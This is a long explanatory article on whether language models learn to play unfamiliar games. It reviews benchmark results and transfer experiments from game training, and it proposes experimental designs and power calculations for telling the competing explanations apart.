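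These cases show that agents can have the right advice and still not use it. The first strategy guide for Earthborne Rangers had a similarly modest effect. Explicit steps helped more there, which fits the researchers' argument that agents often fail to turn principles such as "preserve mobility" into a procedure for rejecting bad moves. But the researchers chose these records to illustrate kinds of failure, so we can't tell how common each kind is.

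The study's results agree with Epoch AI's July results but weaken the explanation Epoch AI gave for them. The agents failed to improve steadily even at Connect 4 and a small version of Othello, so unfamiliarity can't be the only reason models fail to learn from practice.

Its results conflict with the learning that Epoch AI saw from October onwards, but the two tests are very different. Guo and colleagues compared ways of storing experience, not generations of models. Their games also depend heavily on calculating positions exactly, and good advice doesn't help a player who gets the next position wrong. The researchers describe their human data as an initial reference, and they left out agents that train directly on the games.

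### Steady learning in EdgeBench

One day after Epoch AI reported that models didn't improve with practice, the Chinese research group ByteDance Seed published evidence that they do. *EdgeBench* describes a benchmark of 134 tasks on which agents work for long periods and receive feedback. The agents' average performance closely followed an S-shaped curve, with an R² of 0.998, where 1 would be a perfect fit. The speed of learning also appeared to double about every three months across generations of models.

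The benchmark covers much more than games. Its project page lists work such as auditing insurance claims for fraud, 13 tasks involving proofs in the proof-checking language Lean, and eight games and simulators designed for people (ByteDance Seed, 2026).

A curve of this shape could explain how flat scores turn into clear learning within months. The group calls it log-sigmoid, and one simple curve of this general kind is:

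score = M / (1 + (h / t)²)

Here t is the time spent on a task, M is the highest score the agent can reach, and h is the time it needs to get halfway there. Suppose h is 40 hours for one model, and halves each time the speed of learning doubles. In a ten-hour test, this model reaches 6% of its maximum. A model released three months later, with an h of 20 hours, reaches 20%, and one released six months after the first, with an h of 10 hours, reaches 50%. Testers might see no learning in the first model and plenty in the third, even though the trend stayed the same throughout. These numbers are invented, but the rise in learning scores on EBR-bench between July and October is consistent with this pattern.

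However, on this curve the first model would reach 36% of its maximum if it had 30 hours instead of ten, so longer practice should have revealed its learning. Epoch AI gave models more practice, and their scores stayed flat over 30 playthroughs. The EdgeBench curve therefore doesn't describe what happened in Earthborne Rangers in July.

One likely reason is that the two benchmarks measure different things as learning. ByteDance Seed explains that agents in the proof tasks get guidance along the way and can extend a partial proof, so the work from one hour carries over to the next. In Earthborne Rangers, the board resets after every playthrough, and the model keeps only what it remembers or wrote down. Part of the progress in EdgeBench may come from adding to unfinished work, which an agent could do without getting any better at the task.

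The close fit also describes an average across tasks, so it does not show that agents improve steadily on any single task. An agent's average score could rise along a smooth curve even if it made no progress on each task until it suddenly solved it, as long as it solved different tasks at different times. Its score on some tasks could even stay at zero throughout. The eight games and simulators would make a better comparison with Earthborne Rangers than all 134 tasks, especially if the agents had to start each game again from the beginning.

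## Training on some games and testing on others

In the repeated-play tests, the models' weights stayed fixed. Researchers can also train a model on one game, which changes its weights, and then test it on others. If they train a small open model themselves, they know exactly what training they added.

Researchers start with a model whose weights are public and train a copy of it on game A, usually with reinforcement learning. They then test both the original and the copy on game B and on some tasks that aren't games. The two models were identical before the training, so if the copy does better than the original at B by more than luck would explain, the training on A caused the gain, an effect called transfer.

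The comparison doesn't show whether the copy learned to plan or only to write its answers in the form that the tester's program accepts. *OMEGA* (Dziri, 2025) mentions an extreme case in which random or incorrect rewards raised the accuracy of Alibaba's Qwen models by more than 10 percentage points, by bringing out reasoning they had already learned in pretraining. Most of the experiments below used Qwen models. A good experiment therefore needs a second copy trained on something else, such as mathematics.

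### Sokoban, Tetris and an online shop

*lmgame-Bench* (2025), by Lanxiang Hu and colleagues, includes an early experiment of this kind with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The researchers trained one copy of the model on Sokoban, with a single box on a six-by-six board, and another on a tiny version of Tetris with two kinds of block. They updated each copy's weights at most 200 times. The tests included Blocksworld, a block-stacking puzzle, in three notations, and WebShop, a simulated online shop where the model has to find and buy a particular product. The table shows success rates in per cent.

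| Test | Original model | Copy trained on Sokoban | Copy trained on Tetris |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban, 6×6 board | 11.3 | 24.2 | 13.3 |
| Sokoban, 8×8 board | 5.9 | 9.0 | 6.7 |
| Tetris, one kind of block | 9.0 | 17.6 | 49.5 |
| Tetris, two kinds of block | 4.7 | 5.1 | 14.5 |
| Blocksworld in sentences | 64.7 | 64.1 | 66.2 |
| Blocksworld as a list | 17.9 | 32.7 | 21.5 |
| Blocksworld as a drawn table | 9.0 | 29.5 | 15.2 |
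| School mathematics | 89.5 | 89.0 | 89.0 |
| Database queries | 25.0 | 17.5 | 19.8 |
| WebShop | 7.0 | 19.1 | 13.4 |

Training on Sokoban nearly doubled the score on the easier version of Tetris. On the harder version, the score rose from 4.7% to 5.1%, which is one extra success in 256 attempts. Training on Tetris brought five extra successes on the small Sokoban board and two on the larger one, gains that could also be luck.

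The Sokoban copy improved at Blocksworld only when the blocks appeared as a list or a drawn table, although the puzzle is the same in all three notations. This suggests that the copy had not simply become better at planning. It may have become better at reading symbols laid out in rows.

The prompt format also explains part of the gain. In the main test, the model had to write out its thoughts before each answer, in a fixed format and within a tight length limit. When the researchers removed the written thoughts, the original model's score rose from 11.3% to 21.1% on Sokoban and from 7.0% to 37.9% on WebShop, without any training. A copy trained and tested without written thoughts reached 24.6% and 43.8%, gains of only 3.5 and 5.9 points. Much of the apparent transfer to WebShop probably came from the model learning to handle an awkward format.

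The researchers also trained a copy of the model only on school mathematics, which directly tests whether progress in mathematics improves performance on games. The copy improved little or not at all on Sokoban, Tetris and Blocksworld, as the weak claim predicts. But the original model already solved nearly 90% of the mathematics problems, so it had little room to improve on them.

### Self-play and mathematics

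In self-play, a model plays against itself, so its opponent improves as it does. In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained models this way on noughts and crosses, a three-card version of poker and a simple trading game. They then tested the models on eight sets of questions, six of them in mathematics. None of these questions were in the training.

| Model | Average before (%) | Average after (%) | Gain (points) |
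|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 44.5 | 10.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 49.6 | 10.1 |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 33.8 | 8.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.9 | 2.0 |
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 61.8 | 1.4 |

All the large gains came from base models. The last two models in the table, which had already learned to follow instructions or to reason at length, gained very little. The games may therefore have taught the base models things that ordinary later training also teaches.

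Results on unseen games support this explanation. In Pig Dice, a simple dice game, the 4B base model won 0.2% of its games against Gemini 2.0 Flash, and the copy trained on all three games won 99.8%. The ordinary instruction-following version, which had no self-play training, won 97.6%, so the trained copy's gain over the base model is not strong evidence of transfer. In Snake, the base model won 7.8%, the instruction-following version 25.2% and the game-trained copy 31.6%.

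Liu and colleagues suggest that games could help with mathematics by teaching habits of reasoning that are useful in both. They used GPT-4.1 to look for these habits in the models' games and solutions. Late in training, case-by-case analysis appeared in 72% of games and 71% of mathematics solutions. Calculating expected values, which is useful in poker, appeared in 78% of games but only 28% of solutions. These figures make the explanation plausible, but they don't show that the habits caused the higher scores.

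A later rerun found much less transfer. In *Stratagem*, Feng, Yin and colleagues (2026) used the official SPIRAL code to train the same 4B base model. Averaging the results over the same eight tests gives a rise from about 33.1% to 37.5%, which is 4.4 points instead of 10.5, and a single mathematics test accounts for half of the gain. The score didn't change on one competition, AIME 2024, and fell from 50% to 45% on another, AMC 2023, though that is only two fewer correct answers out of 40. The two teams' test conditions also differed, since their scores for the untrained model don't match. Still, the original 10-point gain now looks like the high end of what to expect.

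Feng and colleagues' own method did better, raising the AIME 2024 score from 10% to 20%, or from three problems to six. But it used GPT-4 to grade how abstract the model's reasoning was and whether that reasoning developed during the game, and these grades affected the reward. Some of the improvement may have come from GPT-4's judgement rather than from the games.

### A hundred games compared with mathematics and code

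The best-controlled comparison is in *GlyphBench*, where Creus Castanyer, Côté and colleagues (2026) used the same method to train three copies of Qwen3.5-4B: one on 100 small games drawn in text symbols, one on 100 mathematics problems and one on 100 programming problems. The three copies and the original then attempted 3,100 problems from Reasoning Gym, a collection of program-generated puzzles that includes algebra, geometry and graphs.

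The original model solved 56.0%, the code-trained copy 59.0%, the mathematics-trained copy 62.3% and the game-trained copy 63.5%. Training on games produced a clear gain of 7.4 points, but training on mathematics produced a gain of 6.3, so most of the gain from games may come from reinforcement learning on almost any task with checkable answers rather than from something special about games.

Playing a hundred games made the trained copy better at short puzzles, but not clearly better at harder work. Its score on recent mathematics competitions went from 78.6% to 78.4%. On two sets of software engineering tasks, its scores went from 9.6% to 7.2% and from 8.0% to 8.9%, changes that could easily be luck.

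### The same training with two different results

*MARSHAL* (2025) reports that self-play on two-player games improved the performance of models working together in groups, but leaves training with more players to later work. In *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on three games for four to six players, some of whom have secret roles. In one of the games, Werewolves, villagers try to find the werewolves among them. The model first imitated the winning moves of stronger models, then learned from its own wins and losses. The researchers tested it on those three games and three others it had not been trained on, against the larger Gemma-3-27B.

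| Stage of training | Wins on the trained games (%) | Wins on the held-out games (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33.3 | 38.6 |
| Imitation | 56.7 | 39.7 |
| Reinforcement learning, first run | 81.1 | 54.4 |
| Reinforcement learning, second run | 81.4 | 38.1 |

The two runs used the same method and did equally well on the games they were trained on. On the held-out games, one gained about 15 points over the imitation stage and the other ended with no gain. The second run had reached 51.4% after 60 updates but lost that improvement by the 180th. He et al. find that long training can lead to formulaic messages and rigid habits, which hurt performance on new games.

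They also did ten runs with a lighter version of the training. All ten scored higher on the held-out games than the model did after the imitation stage, averaging 45.8%. So transfer usually occurred, but the typical gain was closer to 6 points than to 15. Variation between runs matters for the other experiments too. *GlyphBench* had only one run for each kind of training, and its margins of error don't cover this variation, so the game-trained copy's lead of 1.2 points over the mathematics-trained one could disappear in a second run.

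Some of what the model had learned was also specific to its opponent. On the trained games, reinforcement learning raised its win rate by 24 points against Gemma, its training opponent, but by only 11 against Qwen3.8-27B, which it had never faced. In a ranking across a wider range of social games, its gains came from games with hidden roles, while its results at bluffing games and several other kinds didn't change significantly.

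He and colleagues also mention two discouraging results from other teams in 2026. Zhang and colleagues found that basing rewards only on wins and losses doesn't reliably teach models to work out hidden roles. Sarangi and Salam trained small models to work out what other people know or believe. The models improved on tasks like those in their training, but not on tasks with a different structure.

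### New positions, longer problems and new strategies

A model can transfer its skills well to one kind of new problem and badly to another. Tong, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization in LLM Problem Solving*, trained models to find the shortest route on artificial maps, then tested them separately on new maps and on longer routes. The models did well on the new maps but consistently failed when routes were longer than those in training. Reinforcement learning made training more stable without raising the limit set by the training data. Extra computation while answering improved scores but didn't fix the failure on long routes.

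These models appear to generalise when tested only on new maps, but not when tested only on longer routes. A new game can have both unfamiliar rules and longer solutions. In ARC-AGI-3, for example, a model that completes the first few levels of a game and then gets no further may have handled the new rules but not the longer chain of reasoning.

*OMEGA* makes a similar separation in mathematics. Sun, Hu and colleagues, in *OMEGA*, the paper that Dziri summarises, wrote 40 problem generators and used them to build matching training and test sets for three kinds of novelty:

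- **Harder versions.** The model learns to count the rectangles inside an eight-sided figure, then has to do it for a twelve-sided one.
- **Combinations.** It learns to find the greatest common divisor of whole numbers and, separately, to find the roots of polynomials, then has to find the greatest common divisor of two polynomials.
- **New strategies.** It learns to count words by listing cases, then meets a problem where listing is hopeless and the practical method is to count too many and subtract the excess.

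The researchers trained two Qwen2.5 models with 7 billion parameters on 1,000 problems for each experiment. Dziri reports average gains of 38 points on new problems like those in training and 19 points on somewhat harder ones. Scores improved much less on problems that required combining skills, and usually stayed near zero on problems that needed a new strategy. Training on difficulty levels one to four barely helped on level five, so the gain on harder problems was also limited.

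The leading models of early 2025 also did worse as problems got longer, and Dziri mentions accuracy falling from 80% to near zero when a task needed only two or three more steps. An equal chance of error at each step can't explain such a fall, since even doubling a task from three steps to six would then reduce accuracy only from 80% to 64%. Dziri infers that the models had learned patterns for particular levels of difficulty instead of the underlying method. Sun and colleagues attribute some of the errors to the models' tendency to avoid long, tedious calculations.

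In *Let's teach an LLM to play a game*, a self-described side project, James Brand (2026) found a similar mixture in a single puzzle. Brand trained Microsoft's small Phi-1.5 model on the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of discs between pegs without placing a larger disc on a smaller one. In a first run, the model practised with three and four discs. It also learned to solve two-disc puzzles, which it had not practised, and by the end it solved some with five.

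Brand then added puzzles with five and six discs to the training and ran it for five million steps, at a cost of about $30. The model solved about half of a small sample of five-disc puzzles and none with six or seven discs. The six-disc puzzles were in the training, so failing them isn't a failure of transfer. The set-up may have prevented the model from learning them. The model always played its first-choice move, which limited how much it explored. Games also ended after 300 moves, and a six-disc puzzle can need 63 even with perfect play. If the model never found a solution during training, it never received the reward for winning and had very little to learn from.

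Changing the target peg is a better test of transfer because it leaves the difficulty unchanged. In training, the target was always peg 2. The trained model also did well when the target was peg 3, and some runs did far better than the untrained model. But when the target was peg 1, it did much worse than before training. A player who understood the puzzle would find all three targets equally easy. Brand has no explanation for the difference, which could be specific to this small model.

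Experiments on other games also found more transfer to close variations than to harder tasks. In *Odysseus* (2026), researchers took a model that can process images and trained it on five levels of Super Mario Land. It showed clear signs of improvement on the game's other levels and on Super Mario Bros., which looks different but plays in much the same way. *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (2025) compares ordinary reinforcement learning with a form meant to teach models to explore and adapt. Models trained with either method did worse as Sokoban puzzles gained boxes and Minesweeper grids gained mines. At the hardest settings, models trained with the second method scored 10 points higher on Sokoban and 5 points higher on Minesweeper, so the training method affects how well a skill carries over to harder versions of a game.

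### Far transfer in people

People who train in one skill rarely improve much at distant ones either. Psychologists call such improvement far transfer, and chess lessons are a well-known test of it. In 2016, Giovanni Sala and Fernand Gobet combined the results of studies of chess lessons in schools. Pupils who took lessons gained about a third of a standard deviation more than other pupils in school subjects and thinking skills. But very few studies had given the other pupils a different new activity, so the excitement of doing something new could have produced the gain. In a 2017 review that also covered music and memory training, Sala and Gobet found that effects were smaller in better-designed studies, with little or no effect in the best ones.

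People, like language models, can fail to transfer skills from one domain to another. If chess lessons don't noticeably improve children's mathematics, we shouldn't expect training on mathematics to make a language model good at card games.

The usual reply is that people don't need far transfer from any one subject, because they can learn a new game in a few plays. The human results from ARC-AGI-3 and Guo and colleagues' study support this. By contrast, the model in *GlyphBench* made about 1,000 attempts at each of the 100 games, and its average score, on a scale from -1 to 1, rose only from 0.01 to 0.32.

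But the reply is about how quickly a learner picks up a new game using everything it already knows, while most transfer experiments measure what a little extra training adds. Chess lessons add little to the experience a child already brings to any new game, and a few hundred updates on Sokoban may likewise add little to what a language model learned in pretraining. Most of these experiments also test the trained model on the new game without letting it practise first, so a lack of transfer doesn't show that the model would be slow to learn the game.

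### From small models to leading ones

Most of these experiments trained models with between 1 and 8 billion parameters on a handful of games for a few hundred updates. In *lmgame-Bench*, 100 updates took two to three hours on eight processors. AI companies train far larger models for much longer, probably on thousands of kinds of tasks. The small experiments show that transfer can happen and can fail, but we can't tell from them how much would occur at that scale.

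The little evidence on model size shows no clear trend. He and colleagues used the same method on three Qwen3 models. On the held-out games, reinforcement learning added 4 points for the 1.7-billion-parameter model, 15 for the 4-billion model and 7 for the 32-billion model. The 15-point gain comes from the lucky first run, so a repeat could rank the models differently.

There is also little evidence yet that training on more games helps. In SPIRAL, the copy trained on all three games won 72% of its matches on average across three unseen games, compared with 69% for the best copy trained on one. Training on three games is a poor test of the effect of training on thousands of tasks.

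An experiment outside games found broader transfer in a larger model. In *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), researchers trained a 35-billion-parameter model to predict how a computer's command line would respond to an agent's actions. Its score on that task rose by 14 points. Its scores also rose by 12 points for predicting web search results, 12 for software engineering environments and 5 for other software tools, although the training included none of these. The researchers conclude that the model learned general knowledge about how environments respond to actions. But the gains appeared within the first ten updates, which is very quick for learning something new, so the training may instead have brought out knowledge the model already had.

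Only the companies that build leading models could run controlled experiments like these on them, because outsiders can't choose what to leave out of the training.

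## Experiments that could tell the explanations apart

The strong claim, the weak claim, too little scale and an elicitation gap could each explain a flat score at an unfamiliar game, but they make different predictions about what would raise it.

| Change | Strong claim | Weak claim | Too little scale | Elicitation gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scale the model on the same kinds of data | Play stops improving while still poor | Little gain at unfamiliar games | Finer measures improve first, then wins | Little gain with the old harness |
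| Improve the harness | Small gain | Small gain | Small gain | Large gain with the same weights |
| Supply expert advice | Small gain | Some gain, in that game only | More gain in larger models | Large gain |
| Train on related games | Little gain at new games | Gain only at close relatives | Some gain, more in larger models | Quick gain, even from training on other tasks |
| Train on the game itself | Gain that doesn't carry over to new games | Large gain at that game | Slow gain in small models, quick in large ones | Large gain after very little training |

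More than one explanation can be true at once. A model may generalise badly and also have a poor harness, so a better harness would raise its score only part of the way.

Training on the game itself is the least informative test of the two claims about limits, because the game is then no longer unfamiliar and the model may improve without understanding it. *Generalization or Memorization?* (2026) describes a model with only 25 million parameters that can do nothing except chess puzzles. On a large sample of beginners' puzzles, it still beat recent open language models trained on chess. Checking what else improves is more informative. In *ChessArena* (2025), a Qwen model trained on chess also got better at a mathematics competition and a set of logic puzzles, which the weak claim would not lead us to expect. The gains seem to have come mostly from reinforcement learning, though, so training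 on other checkable tasks might have helped too, as it did in *GlyphBench*.

The effect of expert advice is also hard to interpret. *Continual-ARC* (2026) told agents to write a program for each puzzle, check it, save it and reuse it. In one set-up this made no measurable difference. The paper still concluded that the harnesses could have performed well, and blamed both the model's judgement and the harnesses' prompts. When advice does help, the improvement alone doesn't show whether the judgement or the prompts were at fault.

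### A family of models trained on known data

Researchers could train models of several sizes on the same text, keep a full record of that text, and invent the test games only after training ends. If a larger model then scored higher, the reason could not be that its training text covered a greater number of similar games. The researchers would need enough text to train the largest model.

The control is a set of well-known games of about the same difficulty. If play at the invented games improves with model size until the models win, that counts against the strong claim. If the gap between invented and well-known games also closes, that counts against the weak claim. If only the well-known games improve, and the finer measures stay flat for the invented ones, that counts against the scaling explanation. But no finite family of models could prove the strong claim, since a larger model might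 still succeed.

Each size also needs several copies that start from different random weights, because success can depend partly on chance, as it did in the addition experiment. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) examined ten copies of small open models at each size. The same ability appeared at different points in training in different copies, though earlier on average in larger models.

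### Crossing models with harnesses

In a crossed design, testers run every model with every harness and keep the tasks, time limits and scoring the same. The smallest version has two models and two harnesses. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used three of each on 100 software tasks, with two runs per combination. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved.

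| Model | Minimal harness | Improved harness | Full harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5 | 56.5 | 65.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0 | 58.5 | 63.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0 | 59.0 | 60.5 |

In one study, changing the harness changed scores by 8.5 to 13 points, while changing the model changed them by only 2.5 to 5, but the researchers had deliberately chosen models of similar ability. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) found that, across a range of benchmarks, the effects of different models varied over a range 5.2 times as wide as the effects of different harnesses. Both ratios depend on which models and harnesses the researchers included, so neither applies generally.

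The ranking of the three models also changes between harnesses, but some leads are only half a point and could be due to chance. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) tested 15 tasks per combination and found that chance variation was about as large as the differences between harnesses. *MedicalHarness* (2026) therefore splits the variation in scores into parts due to the model, the harness, how well the two suit each other, and differences between repeated runs.

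To test for a limit on generalisation, the grid should also include a familiar game of similar length and difficulty. If a general-purpose harness raises play at the unfamiliar game to the level of the familiar one, that counts against both claims about limits. If several good harnesses help only with the familiar game, an elicitation gap becomes an unlikely explanation. *Schema* shows how large a harness's effect can be: its harness raised the same models' scores on the public ARC-AGI-3 games from between 1.2% and 20.2% to between 86.1% and 99.2%. However, there was no familiar game for comparison, and the games were already public.

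Testers can also change one part of a harness at a time, which would separate the effects of the two settings in OpenAI's July experiment. *When the harness decides success* (Lencevicius, 2026) used this method to test Gemini 3.8 Flash on four ARC-AGI-3 games.

| Older turns | Prompt invites notes | Private reasoning kept | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted | Yes | No | 9.2 |
| Summarised | Yes | No | 63.1 |
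| Summarised | No | No | 36.3 |
| Summarised | No | Yes | 71.8 |

Summarising older turns instead of deleting them closed most of the gap, even without the private reasoning. These figures are very uncertain because each comes from one counted run per game, and two runs of the same game with the first version scored 58 and 18. Lencevicius also chose games on which the harness was already known to matter a lot.

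A simpler experiment in the same study separated forgetting from inability. A model had to use a fact it had seen much earlier, after the harness had deleted that fact. The model succeeded every time when it could look the fact up again, but only 7.5% of the time when it couldn't, about the same as guessing.

### Taking games out of the training data

The weak claim is about training data, so the most direct test is to remove some. Researchers could train one model on text with all games removed and another on text with the same amount of random material removed, then vary how much mathematics, code and other non-game material each model received. If the model that had never seen a game played better as its non-game training increased, this would count against the weak claim. If only the model that had seen games improved, this would count against the idea that general progress is enough.

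Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, ran a similar experiment within chess. They trained models on games in which no check ever occurs, then gave them positions where the king was in check. The models had still learned a lot about this situation. Among the legal replies, they ranked the move actually played first 65% to 68% of the time, compared with 68% to 71% for models with ordinary training.

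But the models had not fully learned the rule. The researchers trained another model on ordinary games but never trained it to predict a reply to check. It gave 48% of its probability to moves that ignored the check, compared with 2% for a normally trained model.

Much of these models' skill at handling check seems to have come from training on closely related positions. When the researchers also removed positions where a careless move would expose the king, the estimated benefit of the remaining data fell by 63%. Removing random positions reduced it by 19% or 33%. This fits a mild version of the weak claim, in which skill extends beyond the training data but mainly to similar cases.

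Check is only one rule within a game that the models knew well. Removing all games from a general language model's training data would be a much harder test, and harder to do properly. A filter will miss some material, such as a card game described in a novel. Researchers would also have to decide beforehand whether a logic puzzle counts as a game.

### Fine-tuning as a probe

If a model never wins, researchers can investigate how close it is to winning by fine-tuning it, which means giving it a little extra training on the task.

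Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, used this method to predict when larger models would start to succeed. They took versions of a 3-billion-parameter model from different points in its training, all of which scored near chance on four tests of mathematics, knowledge, common sense and grammar. They fine-tuned these versions on different numbers of examples and described the scores with this equation:

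score = A × max(E − L, 0) + B

Here L is the model's pretraining loss, B is the score at chance level, and A sets how fast scores rise once the loss falls below E. More fine-tuning raises E, so weaker models start to succeed. The researchers could use the way E changes with the number of examples to estimate its value without fine-tuning.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that E is 2.2 with 8,000 examples, 2.1 with 2,000 and 2.0 with 500. Each time the number of examples falls to a quarter, E falls by 0.1. If this trend continues, E will be about 1.7 with eight examples, which would fit in a prompt. A developer could then predict that models will start to succeed without fine-tuning once their loss falls to about 1.7.

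Snell and colleagues predicted E to within 0.1 on all four tests, but only for models trained with 1.9 to 4.3 times as much compute. None of the tests was a game. They also warn that fine-tuning may work less well on tasks that combine many skills, as most long games do.

Fine-tuning can also teach a skill from scratch, so the probe needs a control. Marosi and Antal took models that had learned chess without seeing replies to check, and trained them on either the real rule for escaping check or a scrambled version, in which a fixed code replaced each correct move with another. New models learned both rules equally fast. Models that already knew the rest of chess needed 2.4 to 16 times as much data for the scrambled rule as for the real one, so they must have been using what they already knew. They learned the real rule with less than 1% of the data that a new model needed, or 3.1% to 7.5%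 counting the warm-up before training on replies to check began.

Testers could fine-tune one copy of a model on an unfamiliar game and another on a scrambled version of it. If the model learns the real game much faster and from very few examples, it was probably already close to playing it well, which fits the scaling explanation or an elicitation gap. If it learns both equally slowly, those two explanations lose support. A defender of the weak claim could reply that even a few hundred examples amount to training in a new field, so both sides would have to agree beforehand on how much training counts as a little.

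Marosi and Antal also found that a low score gives very little information about how close a model is to success. In pairs of models that scored near the bottom, the higher-scoring model needed less data to learn the skill only 53% of the time, barely better than chance. A measure based on the models' general progress correctly predicted which model would need less data in 85% of pairs.

Fine-tuning can also have narrow effects. One model was fine-tuned on about 3,000 examples of replies to checks by a knight. The share of its probability that went to legal moves rose from 57% to 90% in such positions, but fell from 39% to 35% in positions where the only legal reply was to block the check. Testers should therefore also try the fine-tuned model on parts of the game that the examples left out.

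The type of fine-tuning doesn't show whether a skill is new. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) points out that good demonstrations can teach a model to do things it could not do before, while reinforcement learning may only make existing behaviour more common.

### Secret games that testers use once

The last design uses new games for each round of testing and keeps them secret until the round begins. Programs can help make these games. In *Measuring General Intelligence with Generated Games* (2025), language models wrote the rules and code for two-player games, and the tested models played against agents trained on each game. The researchers can generate replacements if the games leak into training data. *AI GameStore* (2026) warns that fully automatic generation can produce games that are unplayable, lack structure or have little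 in common with what people play.

New games may also be easier or harder than the old ones. To check this, testers can run an older model, with its weights unchanged, on both sets. Suppose it wins 20% of the games in each set, so the two sets are about equally hard for it, and a newer model wins 80% of the old games and 50% of the new ones. Of the newer model's 60-point improvement over the older model on the old games, 30 points carried over to the new, unseen games. The other 30 probably came from training on the old games or close imitations.

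If scores stay high each time the games change, that counts against both claims about limits. If scores drop each time and recover only after the new games become public, that supports the weak claim. The new games have to differ in kind from the old ones, because keeping them secret doesn't prevent training on similar ones.

### Why forecasts must come first

After seeing almost any result, people can adjust claims about limits, emergence or investment to fit it. They can prevent this by registering a forecast, which means publishing the prediction, the test and the method of analysis before the results exist.

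Lencevicius registered two competing predictions about the gap between the standard harness and the provider's adapter. The first was that keeping the private reasoning would account for at least half of the gap. The second was that it would account for at most half, and the handling of older turns for at least a third. The measured share for private reasoning was 57%, so the first prediction held. But Lencevicius had changed a rule after seeing how one run had gone, which replaced a score of 71 with one of 18. Under the original rules, the share was 35% and neither prediction held in full. Lencevicius published the original plan and every change to it.

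Registered forecasts can also work for abilities that appear suddenly. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, trained small models that learned to continue repeated patterns. An internal sign appeared before the ability did, and Howe predicted that the ability would follow 825 to 1,125 training steps later. The prediction was correct for 10 of 10 models in one new set-up and 9 of 10 in another. Howe also trained models that could not acquire the ability. The sign never appeared in these models in the same two set-ups, but it appeared in all ten that were trained on an artificial language designed to mislead the forecast. A forecast about games needs similar controls, such as a game decided purely by chance, at which no model should improve.

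Each side would have to commit to something different:

- Defenders of the strong claim would name the models that count as the present kind, a score that none of them will reach, and the amount of compute up to which they stand by this.
- Defenders of the weak claim would say how to judge whether a game is close to the training data, and how large a gap between familiar and unfamiliar games they expect to remain.
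- Those who expect scale to be enough would choose a finer measure, say how fast it will improve, and name the size of model that should start to win.
- Those who suspect an elicitation gap would list the harness changes they want to try and the gain they expect, and accept the score if none of the changes works.

### How many runs a test needs

Even a well-designed experiment can miss a real effect if it is too small. Suppose that testers want to detect a gain of 2 objectives in a board game like the one in EBR-bench, and that scores again vary from run to run with a standard deviation of 3. They compare two conditions, such as play with and without practice. They accept a 5% risk of a false alarm and want an 80% chance of detecting a real gain. The number of runs for each condition is:

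n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (3 / 2)² ≈ 35.3

The experiment therefore needs about 36 runs per condition. The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. If a run takes ten playthroughs with practice and two without, the total is 432 playthroughs.

With only five runs per condition, the smallest gain they could detect reliably is:

2.8 × 3 × √(2/5) ≈ 5.3 objectives

The formula's result is slightly too low for such small samples, and a more exact calculation gives about 6. A real gain of 2 objectives would go undetected more than four times out of five. Even if the two measured averages were identical, the true difference could easily be as large as 4 objectives in either direction.

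Finding "no significant improvement" after five runs is therefore almost no evidence that a model can't learn. In this example, that result has a probability of 0.95 if the gain is zero and about 0.82 if the gain is 2, so it multiplies the odds of no gain by only 1.16. With 36 runs, the probability of that result if the gain is 2 falls to 0.20, and it multiplies the odds by 4.75. Testers should report the range of gains consistent with their data, so that readers can see whether a useful gain is still possible.

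Small tests can also exaggerate success. With five runs per condition, a measured gain must be at least 3.7 objectives to count as significant. If the true gain is 2, any measured gain that reaches this threshold will be at least 1.85 times the true one.

This much variation is common in tests of AI agents. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran six combinations of model and harness ten times each on 500 software tasks, at two settings for how randomly the model chooses its words. The best and worst runs of the same setup differed by 2.2 to 6 percentage points. One agent solved 34.4% of tasks on an average attempt, 52.9% at least once in five attempts, and 15.5% in all five. A single failure is therefore weak evidence that a model can't do a task.

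Testers need fewer runs if they pair them. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends comparing two models question by question. In a card game, testers could use the same shuffled decks in both conditions. If this gave the paired scores a correlation of 0.5, they would need about 18 pairs instead of 36 runs per condition. Miller also warns against treating related questions as independent, which in one real case made the margin of error about three times too small. Levels of a single game are related in the same way, so for claims about unfamiliar games in general, ten runs of each of ten games give much stronger evidence than a hundred runs of one.

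### Who can run these experiments

Researchers outside AI labs can test each model with each harness, write new games and keep them secret, and fine-tune models whose weights are public. All the model calls in Lencevicius's study cost about $750, though a version with enough runs would cost far more. Even without training records, outside researchers can sometimes estimate how familiar a task is to a model, as Pleiss and colleagues did by checking chess positions against a database of games.

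Outsiders can train a family of models on known data, or remove games from the data, only with smaller models. Marosi and Antal, who work at a university, trained models with up to 7 billion parameters.

For the leading models, these two designs require the companies' data and training records, as does checking that a secret game is unfamiliar to a model. A company could let an independent auditor search its pretraining text and reinforcement learning environments for material resembling the test games, without making either public.
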